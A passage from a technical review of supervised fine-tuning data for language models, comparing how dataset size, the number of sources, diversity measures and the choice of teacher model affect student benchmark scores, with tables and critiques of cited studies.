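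Licences further limit which models can serve as teachers. Providers of closed models commonly forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. Ma and colleagues discarded the original LMSYS responses partly because some came from proprietary models and the team wanted to release its data under a permissive licence. NVIDIA, in *Build Custom Reasoning Models with Advanced, Open Post-Training Datasets*, describes using open models whose terms allow commercial use. Models with open weights can still carry restrictions. Feuer and Hegde warn that the licence of each model in their collection also applies to the responses it wrote, so a developer who combines several teachers has to comply with the terms of all of them.

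## Does performance keep rising as the dataset grows?

The simplest way to find out whether size matters is to train one student on larger and larger samples of the same dataset. Guha and colleagues did this with samples of 316 to 31,600 examples after each step of building OpenThoughts3, and then with the finished dataset up to its full 1.2 million. Scores generally rose with size, and better recipes moved the whole curve upwards. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the large end:

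| Test | Before training | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 41.0 | 53.3 |
| AMC 2023, an easier mathematics contest | 53.0 | 86.8 | 93.5 |
| MATH500 | 70.8 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 36.2 | 43.7 | 64.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 24.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 |

The last twelvefold increase in dataset size added 12 to 15 points on the AIME tests and 21 on programming, but only 1 on MATH500, where there was little left to gain. Size didn't help on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge across many subjects. The final model scored 10.2 on the test's multiple-choice questions, below the untrained student's 12.7.

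With about 1,000 examples, OpenThoughts3 also gave better results than the small curated sets LIMO and s1.1, a version of s1 with answers from DeepSeek-R1. The comparison is a little unfair to the curated sets, because OpenThoughts3 had a better teacher and the student was much smaller than the 32-billion-parameter models those sets were built for. Still, it suggests that curation and scale are compatible, since a carefully built recipe was ahead at 1,000 examples and its results kept improving as the dataset grew well beyond that.

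A better data recipe can also partly make up for a smaller dataset. Training on 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3 gave higher scores on AIME 2025 (41.0 against 38.7) and GPQA than training on the team's previous dataset, OpenThoughts2, which had a million examples. Scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench were lower.

Guha and colleagues also trained for longer on larger samples. They tuned the settings for each size, which works out to about 130 updates for 316 examples and 1,200 for 31,600, so their curves show roughly the best result they could get at each size. Kopiczko and colleagues found that many passes over a small set worked better than fewer passes over a larger one, but this doesn't conflict with the first result because they fixed the number of updates.

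In Kopiczko and colleagues' own data, larger datasets also helped when the number of passes stayed the same. After 16 passes over mathematics traces from Qwen3-8B, the student averaged 26.1 with 400 examples and 35.5 with 1,600. With traces from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the averages were 20.6 and 20.8, so more data from a poor teacher may not help.

### Diminishing returns

An early attempt to put a formula on this growth came from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, who fine-tuned models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarisation. The loss followed a power law:

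$$L(D) = \frac{A}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$D$ is the number of examples, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however much of this data the model saw. $A$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the task and the model. Take the invented values $A = 0.564$, $\beta = 0.15$ and $E = 0.5$:

| Examples | Reducible loss, $A/D^{\beta}$ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.200 | 0.700 |
| 10,000 | 0.142 | 0.642 |
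| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.071 | 0.571 |

Growing the dataset from 1,000 to 10,000 examples lowers the loss by 0.058, while growing it from 100,000 to a million lowers it by 0.029. The second increase adds 100 times as many examples and lowers the loss half as much, so its average new example has about 1/200 of the effect. With this $\beta$, halving the reducible loss always takes about 100 times as much data.

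This law is a poor guide to reasoning models. It comes from work on narrow tasks that predates long reasoning traces. It also predicts loss, and a higher loss doesn't always mean lower benchmark scores. When Kopiczko and colleagues trained for more passes, loss on held-out traces rose substantially while benchmark accuracy improved.

It still helps to think in multiples of the dataset size. *SWE-Master* (2026), on agents that fix software, reports that the share of issues its agent resolved grew roughly logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of the data added about the same number of percentage points. The share rose from 6.2% without fine-tuning to 57.8% with 60,000 examples. The agent also needed fewer turns per task, about 94 instead of 115.

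The paper also describes a plateau beyond 48,000 examples, but this is weak evidence of a ceiling. Going from 48,000 to 60,000 examples is only about a third of a doubling, so even a still-rising curve would look fairly flat over that range.

### Which skills keep improving

General instruction data gives a different picture from reasoning traces. Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on all of Tülu 3 and all of SmolTalk, and also on samples of about 100,000 examples from each. They made the samples to test ways of selecting data, but the results also show what ten times as much data adds:

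| Test | Base model | Tülu 3 sample | Tülu 3 in full | SmolTalk sample | SmolTalk in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, exact instructions | 12.5 | 66.0 | 74.1 | 65.7 | 74.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 50.6 | 65.9 | 74.4 | 67.7 | 74.8 |
| HumanEval, short programs | 34.8 | 50.6 | 58.5 | 52.4 | 54.5 |
| MMLU, broad knowledge | 65.0 | 63.3 | 62.9 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
| HellaSwag, everyday common sense | 61.4 | 60.5 | 60.9 | 62.2 | 61.5 |

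The first 100,000 examples brought most of the improvement, especially on IFEval. The next 850,000 or more still added 7 to 9 points on IFEval and GSM8K. Scores on knowledge and common sense hardly changed at either size.

Post-training added almost no knowledge, which partly supports the superficial alignment hypothesis. But models kept getting better at following precise instructions and solving multi-step problems as the dataset grew well beyond the 1,000 examples that LIMA used.

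### New questions or new answers

A dataset can grow through new questions or through more answers to the old ones, and the answers are usually easier to get. Guha and colleagues compared 1, 4 and 16 answers per question while keeping the dataset at 31,600 rows. These are the averages over their eight tests, with duplicate questions removed for mathematics and science but not for code, as in the final dataset:

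| Answers per question | Mathematics data | Code data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.7 | 39.8 | 35.0 |
| 4 | 39.2 | 41.2 | 35.8 |
| 16 | 40.1 | 41.3 | 36.2 |

(The paper's main text names four answers as the best choice for mathematics, but its full results put one answer first.)

Using sixteen answers per question instead of one lowered the mathematics score by 1.6 points and raised the code and science scores by slightly more than a point. These differences are small for a sixteenfold cut in the number of questions, given standard errors of about half a point. The team chose 16 for every domain because it lets the data from a source grow much further. The test kept the dataset size fixed, so it can't show how long that growth will keep helping.

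The full dataset has 1.2 million rows, with 16 answers to each of about 75,000 questions. A random sample of 100,000 rows would include roughly 56,000 of those questions. If the team sampled at random, increasing the dataset from 100,000 to 1.2 million rows mostly added new answers to questions the student had already seen. The increase still raised the AIME 2024 score by 15 points, although longer training may explain part of this.

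Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, tried to measure the two kinds of growth separately. They built seven datasets of mathematics and code, from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. The first four had one response per prompt, and later ones had more of both. They then fitted this equation to the seven results:

$$z = a \log_2 x + b \log_2 y + c$$

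One study modeled average accuracy on four tests using the logarithms of the number of different prompts and the number of responses per prompt. With both logarithms on a common scale, the coefficient was 4.83 for prompts and 2.64 for responses per prompt, and the study concluded that adding new prompts may matter more than adding responses to each prompt.

That conclusion is plausible, but the regression is weak evidence for it. An equation with three free constants will often fit seven points closely, so the $R^2$ of 0.989 adds little support. The coefficients are also standardized, so each gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation change, whose size depends on how widely the team varied that quantity. They therefore don't show how doubling the prompts compares with doubling the responses.

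The last two datasets allow a cleaner comparison because their prompts are nearly the same. The larger one has almost twice as many responses to each prompt, and the model trained on it scored 49.3 on AIME 2025, up from 41.3 with the smaller one. Both models had stopped improving after five or six passes, so the student probably learned something from the new responses that it would not have learned from more passes over the old ones.

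Performance stopped rising much sooner in agent training. When Raoof and colleagues expanded the dataset from 31,600 to 100,000 examples by collecting new attempts at the same tasks, the score rose by 3 points on their SWE-Bench Verified sample and fell by 2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, both within the margin of error. They suspected that the student model needed more varied tasks, so they added the rewritten versions of the 997 Tezos tasks.

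With the rewritten tasks in the mixture, the same increase in size raised the SWE-Bench score by 7.7 points, to 55.7%, and the Terminal-Bench score by 5.0 points, to 26.2%. These gains can't all be credited to the rewriting, because the other three sources also grew and the team changed how it distributed attempts among the tasks.

In an earlier test with 10,000 examples, none of six ways of rewriting or combining tasks worked better than using the original tasks unchanged. So rewritten tasks are probably no better than the originals, and become useful once the student model has been trained on many attempts at each original.

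Extra answers kept helping in mathematics and code but not for agents, possibly because the agent experiment had fewer distinct questions. It started from 10,000 examples and so had at most 10,000 different tasks, while OpenThoughts3 has about 75,000 questions and the largest AceReason set has about 380,000. A teacher may also find several ways to solve a mathematics problem but fix a given bug in much the same way each time. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation directly.

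### A smaller mixture that matches larger ones

If many of the examples in a large mixture are redundant or poor, a developer should be able to remove them without losing performance. Djuhera and colleagues tried this with TuluTalk, which they selected from Tülu 3 and SmolTalk. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct first rated the quality of every prompt, and each response received a reward score. They then chose examples in two rounds:

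1. **Quality.** They kept conversations with an excellent prompt and the top reward of 5, and single exchanges with an excellent prompt and an above-median reward.
2. **Task balance.** For categories that the first round had cut back too far, they also accepted prompts rated merely good. Single exchanges then needed a reward in the top quarter, while conversations only had to be above the bottom quarter.

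The result has 808,000 examples, fewer than either original. These are the averages over 14 benchmarks for five students:

| Student | Tülu 3 | SmolTalk | TuluTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.32 | 51.38 | 51.62 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 35.16 | 35.49 | 35.89 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 47.68 | 47.85 | 48.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.67 | 47.61 | 48.94 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.45 | 31.92 | 32.68 |

TuluTalk had the highest average score every time, but it never beat the better of the two original datasets by more than half a point. With Llama, it scored two points below Tülu 3 on HumanEval. The detailed results list identical scores for two unrelated benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, which looks like a copying error and makes the averages slightly unreliable. It is safer to say that TuluTalk matched the larger mixtures than that it beat them.

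In an experiment by Djuhera and colleagues, having ten times as much data mattered considerably more than selecting it. When they applied the same rule to the small samples, it selected 83,000 examples, and Llama averaged 48.55 after training on them. That is slightly below the 48.88 it got from the unfiltered SmolTalk sample, and about three points below its average with the full TuluTalk. These results make it hard to accept their conclusion that high-quality samples, rather than quantity, drive the gains.

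The study also lacks a baseline trained on 808,000 examples drawn at random from the two source mixtures, which together have nearly two million. Without that baseline, it is unclear whether the selection rule helped.

### How much fine-tuning to do before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning after SFT can reduce the advantage of a larger SFT set. Liu and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to two of their SFT models. The model trained on the largest dataset led the other by 6.6 points on AIME 2024 before reinforcement learning, but by only 1.6 points afterward.

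Raoof and colleagues argue that "undertrained" models benefit more from reinforcement learning. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only 10,000 agent trajectories, all from one source of software bugs. Reinforcement learning raised its average on three agent benchmarks from 15.1 to 21.7. The same method raised the average of Qwen3-8B without any SFT only from 2.7 to 3.6, probably because almost all of its attempts failed.

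These experiments show that some SFT is needed before reinforcement learning, but not that light SFT is better than heavy SFT, because the paper has no reinforcement learning run that starts from a model given heavy SFT. The size of the gain also depended on the tasks. With seven other sets of reinforcement learning tasks, the same starting model finished between 14.1 and 17.4.

The larger SFT-only model, trained on 100,000 trajectories, averaged 27.4 on seven benchmarks, against 27.9 for the model trained with 10,000 trajectories and reinforcement learning. The SFT-only model was better at fixing software bugs (38.9 against 31.9 on SWE-Bench Verified) and slightly worse at command-line tasks. So reinforcement learning made up for having 90,000 fewer trajectories in the average score, but not in bug fixing.

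A developer with a fixed budget should probably expand reasoning, code and agent data first, and stop adding general chat data much earlier. If the dataset already has tens of thousands of different questions, collecting more answers from a good teacher model is a reasonable way to expand it. With only a few thousand questions, the money is better spent on finding or writing new ones. If reinforcement learning will follow, it makes sense to test it on a modest SFT model before paying for a much larger dataset, especially since the Olmo team found that additional traces can eventually make a model worse.

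## When size is fixed, do more sources help?

To separate the effect of more sources from that of more data, Guha and colleagues split 31,600 questions evenly over the top 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 sources in their OpenThoughts3 ranking. In this table, the first number is the average over all eight tests, and the number in brackets is the average over the tests in the data's own subject:

| Sources | Code data | Mathematics data | Science data |
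|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 (23.1) | 37.6 (60.1) | 33.6 (42.0) |
| 2 | 41.3 (27.3) | 34.3 (55.9) | 33.7 (44.8) |
| 4 | 38.6 (24.2) | 34.7 (56.0) | 32.2 (42.5) |
| 8 | 37.0 (21.8) | 35.8 (54.8) | 31.1 (41.4) |
| 16 | 36.4 (20.8) | 33.8 (50.3) | 30.8 (40.3) |

(The team tested only 14 science sources, so the last science run presumably used all of them.)

For code, two sources gave the best results, and using sixteen instead lowered the score by about five points. Science followed the same pattern, with a smaller drop. For mathematics, one source was best, and the score on the mathematics tests fell by almost ten points as the number of sources rose to sixteen. Guha and colleagues concluded that the quality of the sources matters more than their variety. Their final dataset uses one source for mathematics and two each for code and science.

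Training on each of the two best mathematics sources alone gave overall averages of 38.1 and 37.4, but training on an even mixture of the two gave 34.3. Much of the drop came from the programming tests, where the score fell from 12.1 to 6.9. It is hard to see why combining two good sets of mathematics questions would do that, and the cause may be a single unlucky training run.

### The same test for agents

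Raoof and colleagues repeated the experiment with tasks for computer-using agents, and later ran part of it again with ten times as much data and a 32-billion-parameter student:

| Examples | Sources | SWE-Bench Verified (100 tasks) | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 30.7 | 14.8 | 4.5 | 16.7 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 29.0 | 18.1 | 7.1 | 18.1 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 29.3 | 17.0 | 8.2 | 18.2 |
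| 10,000 | 8 | 28.0 | 15.9 | 8.6 | 17.5 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 26.7 | 19.2 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 20.3 | 18.7 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 45.3 | 36.9 | 21.7 | 34.7 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 49.0 | 38.9 | 22.9 | 36.9 |
| 100,000 | 16 | 40.3 | 33.1 | 20.6 | 31.4 |

At 10,000 examples, the best single source was SWE-smith, a set of synthetic software bugs. Training on it alone gave the highest score on SWE-Bench, which tests bug fixing, but low scores on the command-line tests. Spreading the same number of examples over four sources lowered the SWE-Bench score by 1.3 points and raised the scores on the other two tests by 2.2 and 3.8 points.

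The evidence that four sources are better than one is weaker than the 1.5-point rise in the average suggests. When Raoof and colleagues tested SWE-smith alone at an earlier step, the student averaged 18.8, which is 2.1 points higher than in this run and also higher than the four-source mixture. The best number of sources also depended on the order of the examples. When the team cycled through the sources in turn instead of shuffling the tasks, eight sources did best, with an average of 19.3. So the results favour using between two and eight sources, but don't show which number in that range is best.

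At 100,000 examples, eight sources beat four on all three tests, but the largest lead, 3.7 points on SWE-Bench, is only about 1.6 standard errors. Raoof and colleagues judged the difference unreliable and kept four sources. That is reasonable, though more training runs might show that eight is slightly better. Sixteen sources did worse than both four and eight on every test.

The project by Raoof and colleagues is not evidence that using more than four sources helps at scale. Their introduction can give the opposite impression, because they write that repeating the top few sources brings diminishing returns and that they "therefore expand the set of data sources to increase diversity". But the released dataset still has four sources, and its extra variety comes from the rewritten Tezos tasks.

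### Weaker sources or more variety?

Because both teams added sources in order of rank, any benefit from variety had to make up for a fall in quality.

That fall can be steep because results vary widely between single sources. Across the 95 ways of obtaining agent tasks, scores ranged from 0 to 32.3 on SWE-Bench and from 0.4 to 10.9 on Terminal-Bench. For OpenThoughts3, the overall average ranged from 24.4 to 38.1 across mathematics sources and from 21.9 to 34.3 across science sources. Changing the number of sources moved the average by only three to five points in any domain, so which sources are used matters more than how many.

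A source's rank also depends on the stage of training. A set of short Python problems called pymethods2test ranked 85th of 95 sources for SFT but first of eight for reinforcement learning. SWE-smith, which ranked first for SFT, came sixth for reinforcement learning. Those runs started from a model already trained on SWE-smith tasks, so the model may have had little left to learn from them.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much of the decline comes from weaker sources. If mixing had no effect of its own, a mixture would score about the same as the average of its sources when the student trains on each alone. This table shows how far each shuffled mixture was above or below that average:

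| Sources | Code | Mathematics | Science | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2.7 | −3.5 | −0.5 | +1.9 |
| 4 | +0.6 | −2.5 | −0.9 | +2.6 |
| 8 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +2.3 |
| 16 | +1.1 | −0.8 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| 32 | – | – | – | +2.7 |

For code and science, the mixtures scored about as well as the average of their sources or slightly better, so there is little sign that variety itself did harm. The decline is roughly what one would expect from adding weaker sources. Every agent mixture beat the average of its sources by two to three points. Mathematics is the only area where the mixtures did worse than that average overall, mostly because of the odd result for two sources and a similar one for four.

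These differences are rough estimates because each comes from one training run, and the top-ranked sources tend to have benefited from some luck. Guha and colleagues also repeated questions when a source had fewer than 31,600, which may have lowered the scores of small sources when tested alone. Still, the calculation suggests that the OpenThoughts3 results don't show that using more sources makes models worse.

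A better experiment would try every combination of sources instead of adding them by rank. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which Jung and Jung trained models on every subset of five instruction tasks at four data budgets. The best number of tasks grew with the budget. This fits the idea that variety becomes more useful once a model has seen plenty of each task, but the paper notes that the average effect of a source may also change with the budget, which could produce the same result even if variety has no effect.

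### When a weaker source is worth adding

Agents probably gained more from mixing because the top sources teach different skills. After training on SWE-smith, the student scored 32.3 on SWE-Bench and 6.4 on Terminal-Bench. After training on questions from the SuperUser forum, it scored 13.3 on SWE-Bench and 10.9 on Terminal-Bench. Adding a source like SuperUser lowers the average quality of a mixture but covers skills that SWE-smith teaches less well.

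Suppose a developer can train on 10,000 examples and has two sources. Source A is good for bug fixing and nearly useless for command-line work, while source B is mediocre but covers the command line. These scores are invented:

| Training set | Bug fixing | Command line | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from A | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| 10,000 from B | 20 | 34 | 27 |
| 5,000 from each | 54 | 28 | 41 |

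B is the worse source, averaging 27 to A's 35. But a mixture of the two beats either alone, because the first 5,000 examples from each source provide most of that source's benefit. Replacing half of A with B lowers the score on bug fixing by 6 points and raises the score on command-line tasks by 18.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the developer cares about each skill. Let $w$ be the weight on command-line work, $L$ the loss on bug fixing and $G$ the gain on the command line. Adding B helps if

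$$wG > (1 - w)L, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad w > \frac{L}{L + G}$$

Here the two options break even when the command line gets $6/(6 + 18)$, or 25%, of the weight. A developer who gives it less should train on A alone.

How much weight a developer must give the command line for B to be worth adding depends on the sources. If B were so poor that it raised the command-line score only from 10 to 13, the weight would have to be more than 67%. If A had only 5,000 different tasks, its other 5,000 examples would be repeats, and giving them up might lose 1 point instead of 6. The threshold would then fall to about 5%, and even a developer with little interest in the command line should add B.

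In the real agent experiment, going from one source to four lowered the bug-fixing score by 1.3 points and raised the average of the two command-line tests by 3.0. Four sources therefore score higher overall when the command-line tests carry more than about 31% of the weight. They carried two thirds of it in the average that Raoof and colleagues used, so four sources came out ahead. For a team that only wanted to fix bugs, SWE-smith alone would have been at least as good. Going from four sources to sixteen lowered the SWE-Bench score by 2.7 points and the command-line average by about 1 point, so sixteen sources would score lower than four however the two skills were weighted.

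### Computing diversity from the examples

A count of sources is only a crude guide to variety, so many researchers compute a score from the examples instead. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, compared 11 existing scores and proposed a new one, NovelSum. It starts by turning each example into a vector, called an embedding, so that examples with similar meanings are close together. With the settings the team used, the score for a dataset $X$ is

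$$\text{NovelSum}(X) = \sum_{x_i \in X} \; \sum_{x_j \in X,\, j \ne i} \frac{1}{r_i(j)} \, \sqrt{\sigma(x_j)} \; d(x_i, x_j)$$

$$\sigma(x_j) = \frac{1}{\sum_{k=1}^{10} d(x_j, N_k(x_j))}$$

Here $d$ is the cosine distance between two examples, and $r_i(j)$ is 1 for the example nearest to $x_i$, 2 for the next nearest, and so on, so close neighbours count most. $N_k(x_j)$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $x_j$ in the whole pool the dataset came from. The factor $\sigma$ is large in crowded regions such as mathematics and code, where examples with similar embeddings can still teach a model different things.

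Without $\sigma$, an example whose three neighbours are at distances 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 contributes 0.1 + 0.4/2 + 0.6/3 = 0.5. If the dataset also contained an exact copy of the example, that copy would become its nearest neighbour, at distance 0, and the contribution would fall to 0 + 0.1/2 + 0.4/3 + 0.6/4 ≈ 0.33. A simple sum of distances would not change.

To test the scores, Yang and colleagues built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples from WizardLM, ShareGPT and other sources, trained LLaMA-3-8B on each, and measured performance on two chat benchmarks. NovelSum's correlation with performance was 0.97, and 0.90 in a smaller test with Qwen-2.5-7B. Other scores were less dependable. The correlation for Facility Location, which measures how well a selection covers the full pool, was 0.77 with LLaMA but 0.08 with Qwen. Scores that count distinct words had a weak negative correlation with performance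 for both models.

A correlation of 0.97 overstates how useful NovelSum would be in practice. Some of the 53 datasets were deliberately filled with duplicates, and some of those had only 100 distinct examples among the 10,000. Any reasonable measure should rank these datasets last, so including them raises the correlation. The result also depends on the settings. Dropping the weights for near neighbours cut the correlation to 0.55, and making those weights steeper cut it to 0.81. The Qwen result is some reassurance that the settings don't just happen to suit the LLaMA datasets.

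Yang and colleagues provided stronger evidence by using the score to choose 10,000 training examples. The model trained on them scored 6.47 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.18 for a model trained on a random selection, and 78.1% on AlpacaEval, compared with 75.5%. These are averages of three runs, but both benchmarks test only chat.

Their data also allow a small comparison of sources at a fixed size. Both student models had better chat performance when trained on a random 10,000 examples from the combined pool of WizardLM, ShareGPT and UltraChat than on 10,000 from ShareGPT or WizardLM alone. However, the main comparison doesn't include training on UltraChat alone, so the mixture may have done better only because UltraChat is a better source.

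### Topics, tags and tokens

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, asked what kind of variety matters. They collected 117,000 prompts from four open datasets and regenerated all the responses with one teacher, Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron. From this pool they built datasets of a fixed size that ranged from very narrow to very broad in one of three ways:

- **Topics.** They grouped whole texts into about 2,000 clusters and drew from few or many of them.
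- **Tags.** A language model labelled each text with several tags, such as its intent or subject, and they varied how many different tags the dataset covered.
- **Tokens.** They counted the tokens that appear between 10 and 500 times in the pool, which carry most of the specific meaning, and varied how many of these the dataset covered.

They applied each method to the prompts and to the responses. An AI judge then compared the answers of each trained Llama-2-7B model with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples, where 50 means an equal score. The fitted lines imply these changes in score between the narrowest and the broadest dataset:

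| What varied | Prompts, 10,000 examples | Prompts, 30,000 examples | Responses, 10,000 examples | Responses, 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | +2.4 | +1.5 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Tags | +4.9 | +2.1 | +3.6 | +2.0 |
| Tokens | −5.5 | −1.8 | +5.4 | +10.1 |

Covering more topics helped a little and covering more tags helped more, but both effects were smaller with 30,000 examples. The largest benefit came from varied tokens in the responses, which are the only part of each example used to compute the loss.

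The token result still needs some caution. When Li and colleagues repeated the method with whole words instead of the model's own tokens, the relationship was no longer clear. If a richer vocabulary helps, the benefit should appear with words too. One model also both wrote the training responses and judged the results, although GPT-4o and a Qwen model gave similar trends. The average length of the responses predicted performance better than any measure of diversity, with a correlation of 0.73. But varied tokens still helped when length was held at about 500 tokens, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

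This is good evidence that variety among individual examples matters for chat, but it doesn't test source diversity, because all the prompts came from the same four datasets.

Selecting for variety has been less useful for agents. When Raoof and colleagues selected tasks with diverse embeddings, the student model averaged 14.8, compared with 14.1 for random tasks and 17.4 for the tasks to which GPT-5 gave the longest responses. Guha and colleagues also report weak results for a filter that uses embeddings, but that filter selected questions similar to a set of good examples, so its results are not evidence against diversity.

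### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how broad the target is. A new source can add little to a set of mathematics questions meant for mathematics tests. Broader targets leave more room for gains, and OpenThoughts3 as a whole uses five sources because it has to cover three subjects. *More with Less* (2026), on a model that interprets satellite images, describes a test in which the developers removed some sources but kept the number of examples and training steps the same. Scores fell on the tasks that matched the removed sources (p = 0.04). Those sources may have been better than average, so quality could explain part of the drop. In *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), a method for choosing proportions kept 206 of 309 instruction tasks when the aim was general ability.

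*Davinci-Tool* (2026), on agents that call external software, gives an example of sources that complement each other. Training on one source gave the best score on a function-calling test, 57.4 against 46.6 for another source, but on a test with real tool servers it gave 28.1 against the other's 47.2. Combining all three sources beat the best single source on each of three benchmarks, by 1.7 to 5.6 points. The combined set was also larger, so this is weaker evidence than the fixed-size tests. Adding a source can still do harm, since training on one pair of sources gave 79.4 on a third benchmark, where one of the two alone had given 82.0.

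The gains stop because the sources left after the first few are usually worse and cover much the same ground. The sixteenth-best source of agent tasks averaged 11.6 on its own, against 18.8 for the best, and did not lead on any of the three tests.

However, a small source can run out of new prompts, which is a reason to add more from elsewhere. With 10,000 examples split evenly over four sources, the 997 Tezos tasks would appear about 2.5 times each. With 100,000, they would appear about 25 times each, so even slightly worse new prompts should be worth adding. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) supports this for science and engineering questions. With the total number of examples fixed, training on more questions worked better than training on more responses to fewer questions, and the advantage grew with the total. The extra questions came from the same collection, so a developer with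 a large source can get this benefit without adding another.

A developer can often decide whether to add a source with little compute, by training a small student model on each candidate and comparing their scores on each test, not only the average. A source that leads on one important test is probably worth adding even if its average is mediocre, but one that trails on every test is worth adding only when the better sources have no new prompts left.

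## Which teacher, and one or several?

After choosing the prompts, a developer has to choose which model or models will answer them. In experiments, the strongest available model has repeatedly turned out not to be the best teacher. There is better evidence for using several strong models to add variety, at least when reinforcement learning follows, though much of it doesn't separate the effect of the number of teachers from the effect of their quality.

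### Is the strongest model the best teacher?

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 19 open models answer the same 100,000 synthetic prompts, then trained five small students, of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on each set of answers. They scored each student by its average win rate on two chat benchmarks, with a GPT model as the judge. In several model families, a smaller model was a better teacher than a larger one. Gemma-2-9B beat Gemma-2-27B for almost every student, and Llama-3.1-70B beat Llama-3.1-405B.

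In a second test, on a different 100,000 prompts, GPT-4 also served as a teacher. These are some of the results for a 4-billion-parameter student:

| Teacher | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.2 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.1 | 13.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 13.9 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.5 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.6 | 4.8 |

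One of the largest teachers ranked first, so a small teacher is not inherently better. But the choice of teacher mattered a lot, much more than the choice among one teacher's answers. When Xu and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B answer each prompt five times, training on the best-rated answers instead of the worst-rated ones raised the average score by only about two points.

The ranking of teachers also seems to depend on the student and the test. Ma and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B scored higher on MT-Bench when taught by Llama-3.1-405B than when taught by Gemma-2-27B. In the table above, Gemma-2-27B is well ahead of a Llama teacher, even though the student is a cut-down version of Llama-3.1-8B.

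The strongest teacher has also failed to produce the best student on reasoning tests, which have right answers and don't depend on a judge's taste as the chat results above do. In the last step of building OpenThoughts3, Guha and colleagues compared three teachers on the same questions. DeepSeek-R1 was a stronger model than QwQ-32B, with leads of 9 points on CodeElo, 8 on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench. Yet students trained on QwQ-32B's answers had higher averages over the eight tests, scoring 44.2 against 42.3 when trained on code questions and 44.2 against 41.6 when trained on mathematics questions, with standard errors of about half a point. The team had chosen its questions and filters using R1's answers, which should have favoured R1 if it favoured either.

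When trained on the mathematics questions, QwQ-32B's student scored 6.8 points higher than R1's on mathematics tests but 4 points lower on programming.

The third teacher, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, did far worse. After training on its answers to code questions, the student averaged 0.5 on the programming tests, down from about 17 before any training. A drop to almost zero looks more like a formatting fault, such as code that the grader can't find, than the effect of poor teaching. The result is therefore probably weak evidence of how well Phi-4 reasons.

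Raoof and colleagues found the sharpest mismatch, with agents. Five models attempted the same tasks, and Qwen3-8B trained on 10,000 trajectories from each:

| Teacher | SWE-Bench Verified (100 tasks) | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 8.2 | 18.6 |
| GLM-5 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 7.5 | 18.3 |
| GLM-4.7, compressed | 28.0 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 18.2 |
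| GLM-4.6, compressed | 26.0 | 17.0 | 6.4 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 11.9 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five on these benchmarks, but its student came last on all three. That student averaged 4.5 points below the next-lowest one, a gap well beyond the standard errors. The order of the top three teachers is much less certain, because their students are within half a point of one another. Raoof and colleagues call GLM-4.7 the best teacher because it leads on their standardised score, but Kimi K2.5 leads on the plain average. The newer GLM-4.7 also taught better than GLM-4.6. A model's benchmark scores are thus a poor guide to how well it will teach, though these results don't show that weaker models make better teachers.

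In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, the choice of teacher mattered even though the design largely filtered out wrong answers. Each of the three teachers (AM-Thinking-v1, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1) retried every question until its answer scored at least 0.9 on an automatic check.

### Why a strong model can be a weak teacher

One explanation is that a strong model's answers are too unlike what the student would write. If an answer is full of tokens that the student finds improbable, the student may spend its training on unfamiliar phrasing and large leaps instead of on the method. Xu and colleagues compare this to giving a college textbook to a primary school pupil. They turned the idea into a measure called the compatibility-adjusted reward:

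$$\text{CAR}(D, \theta) = \frac{r(D)}{1 + \beta \, L(D, \theta)}$$

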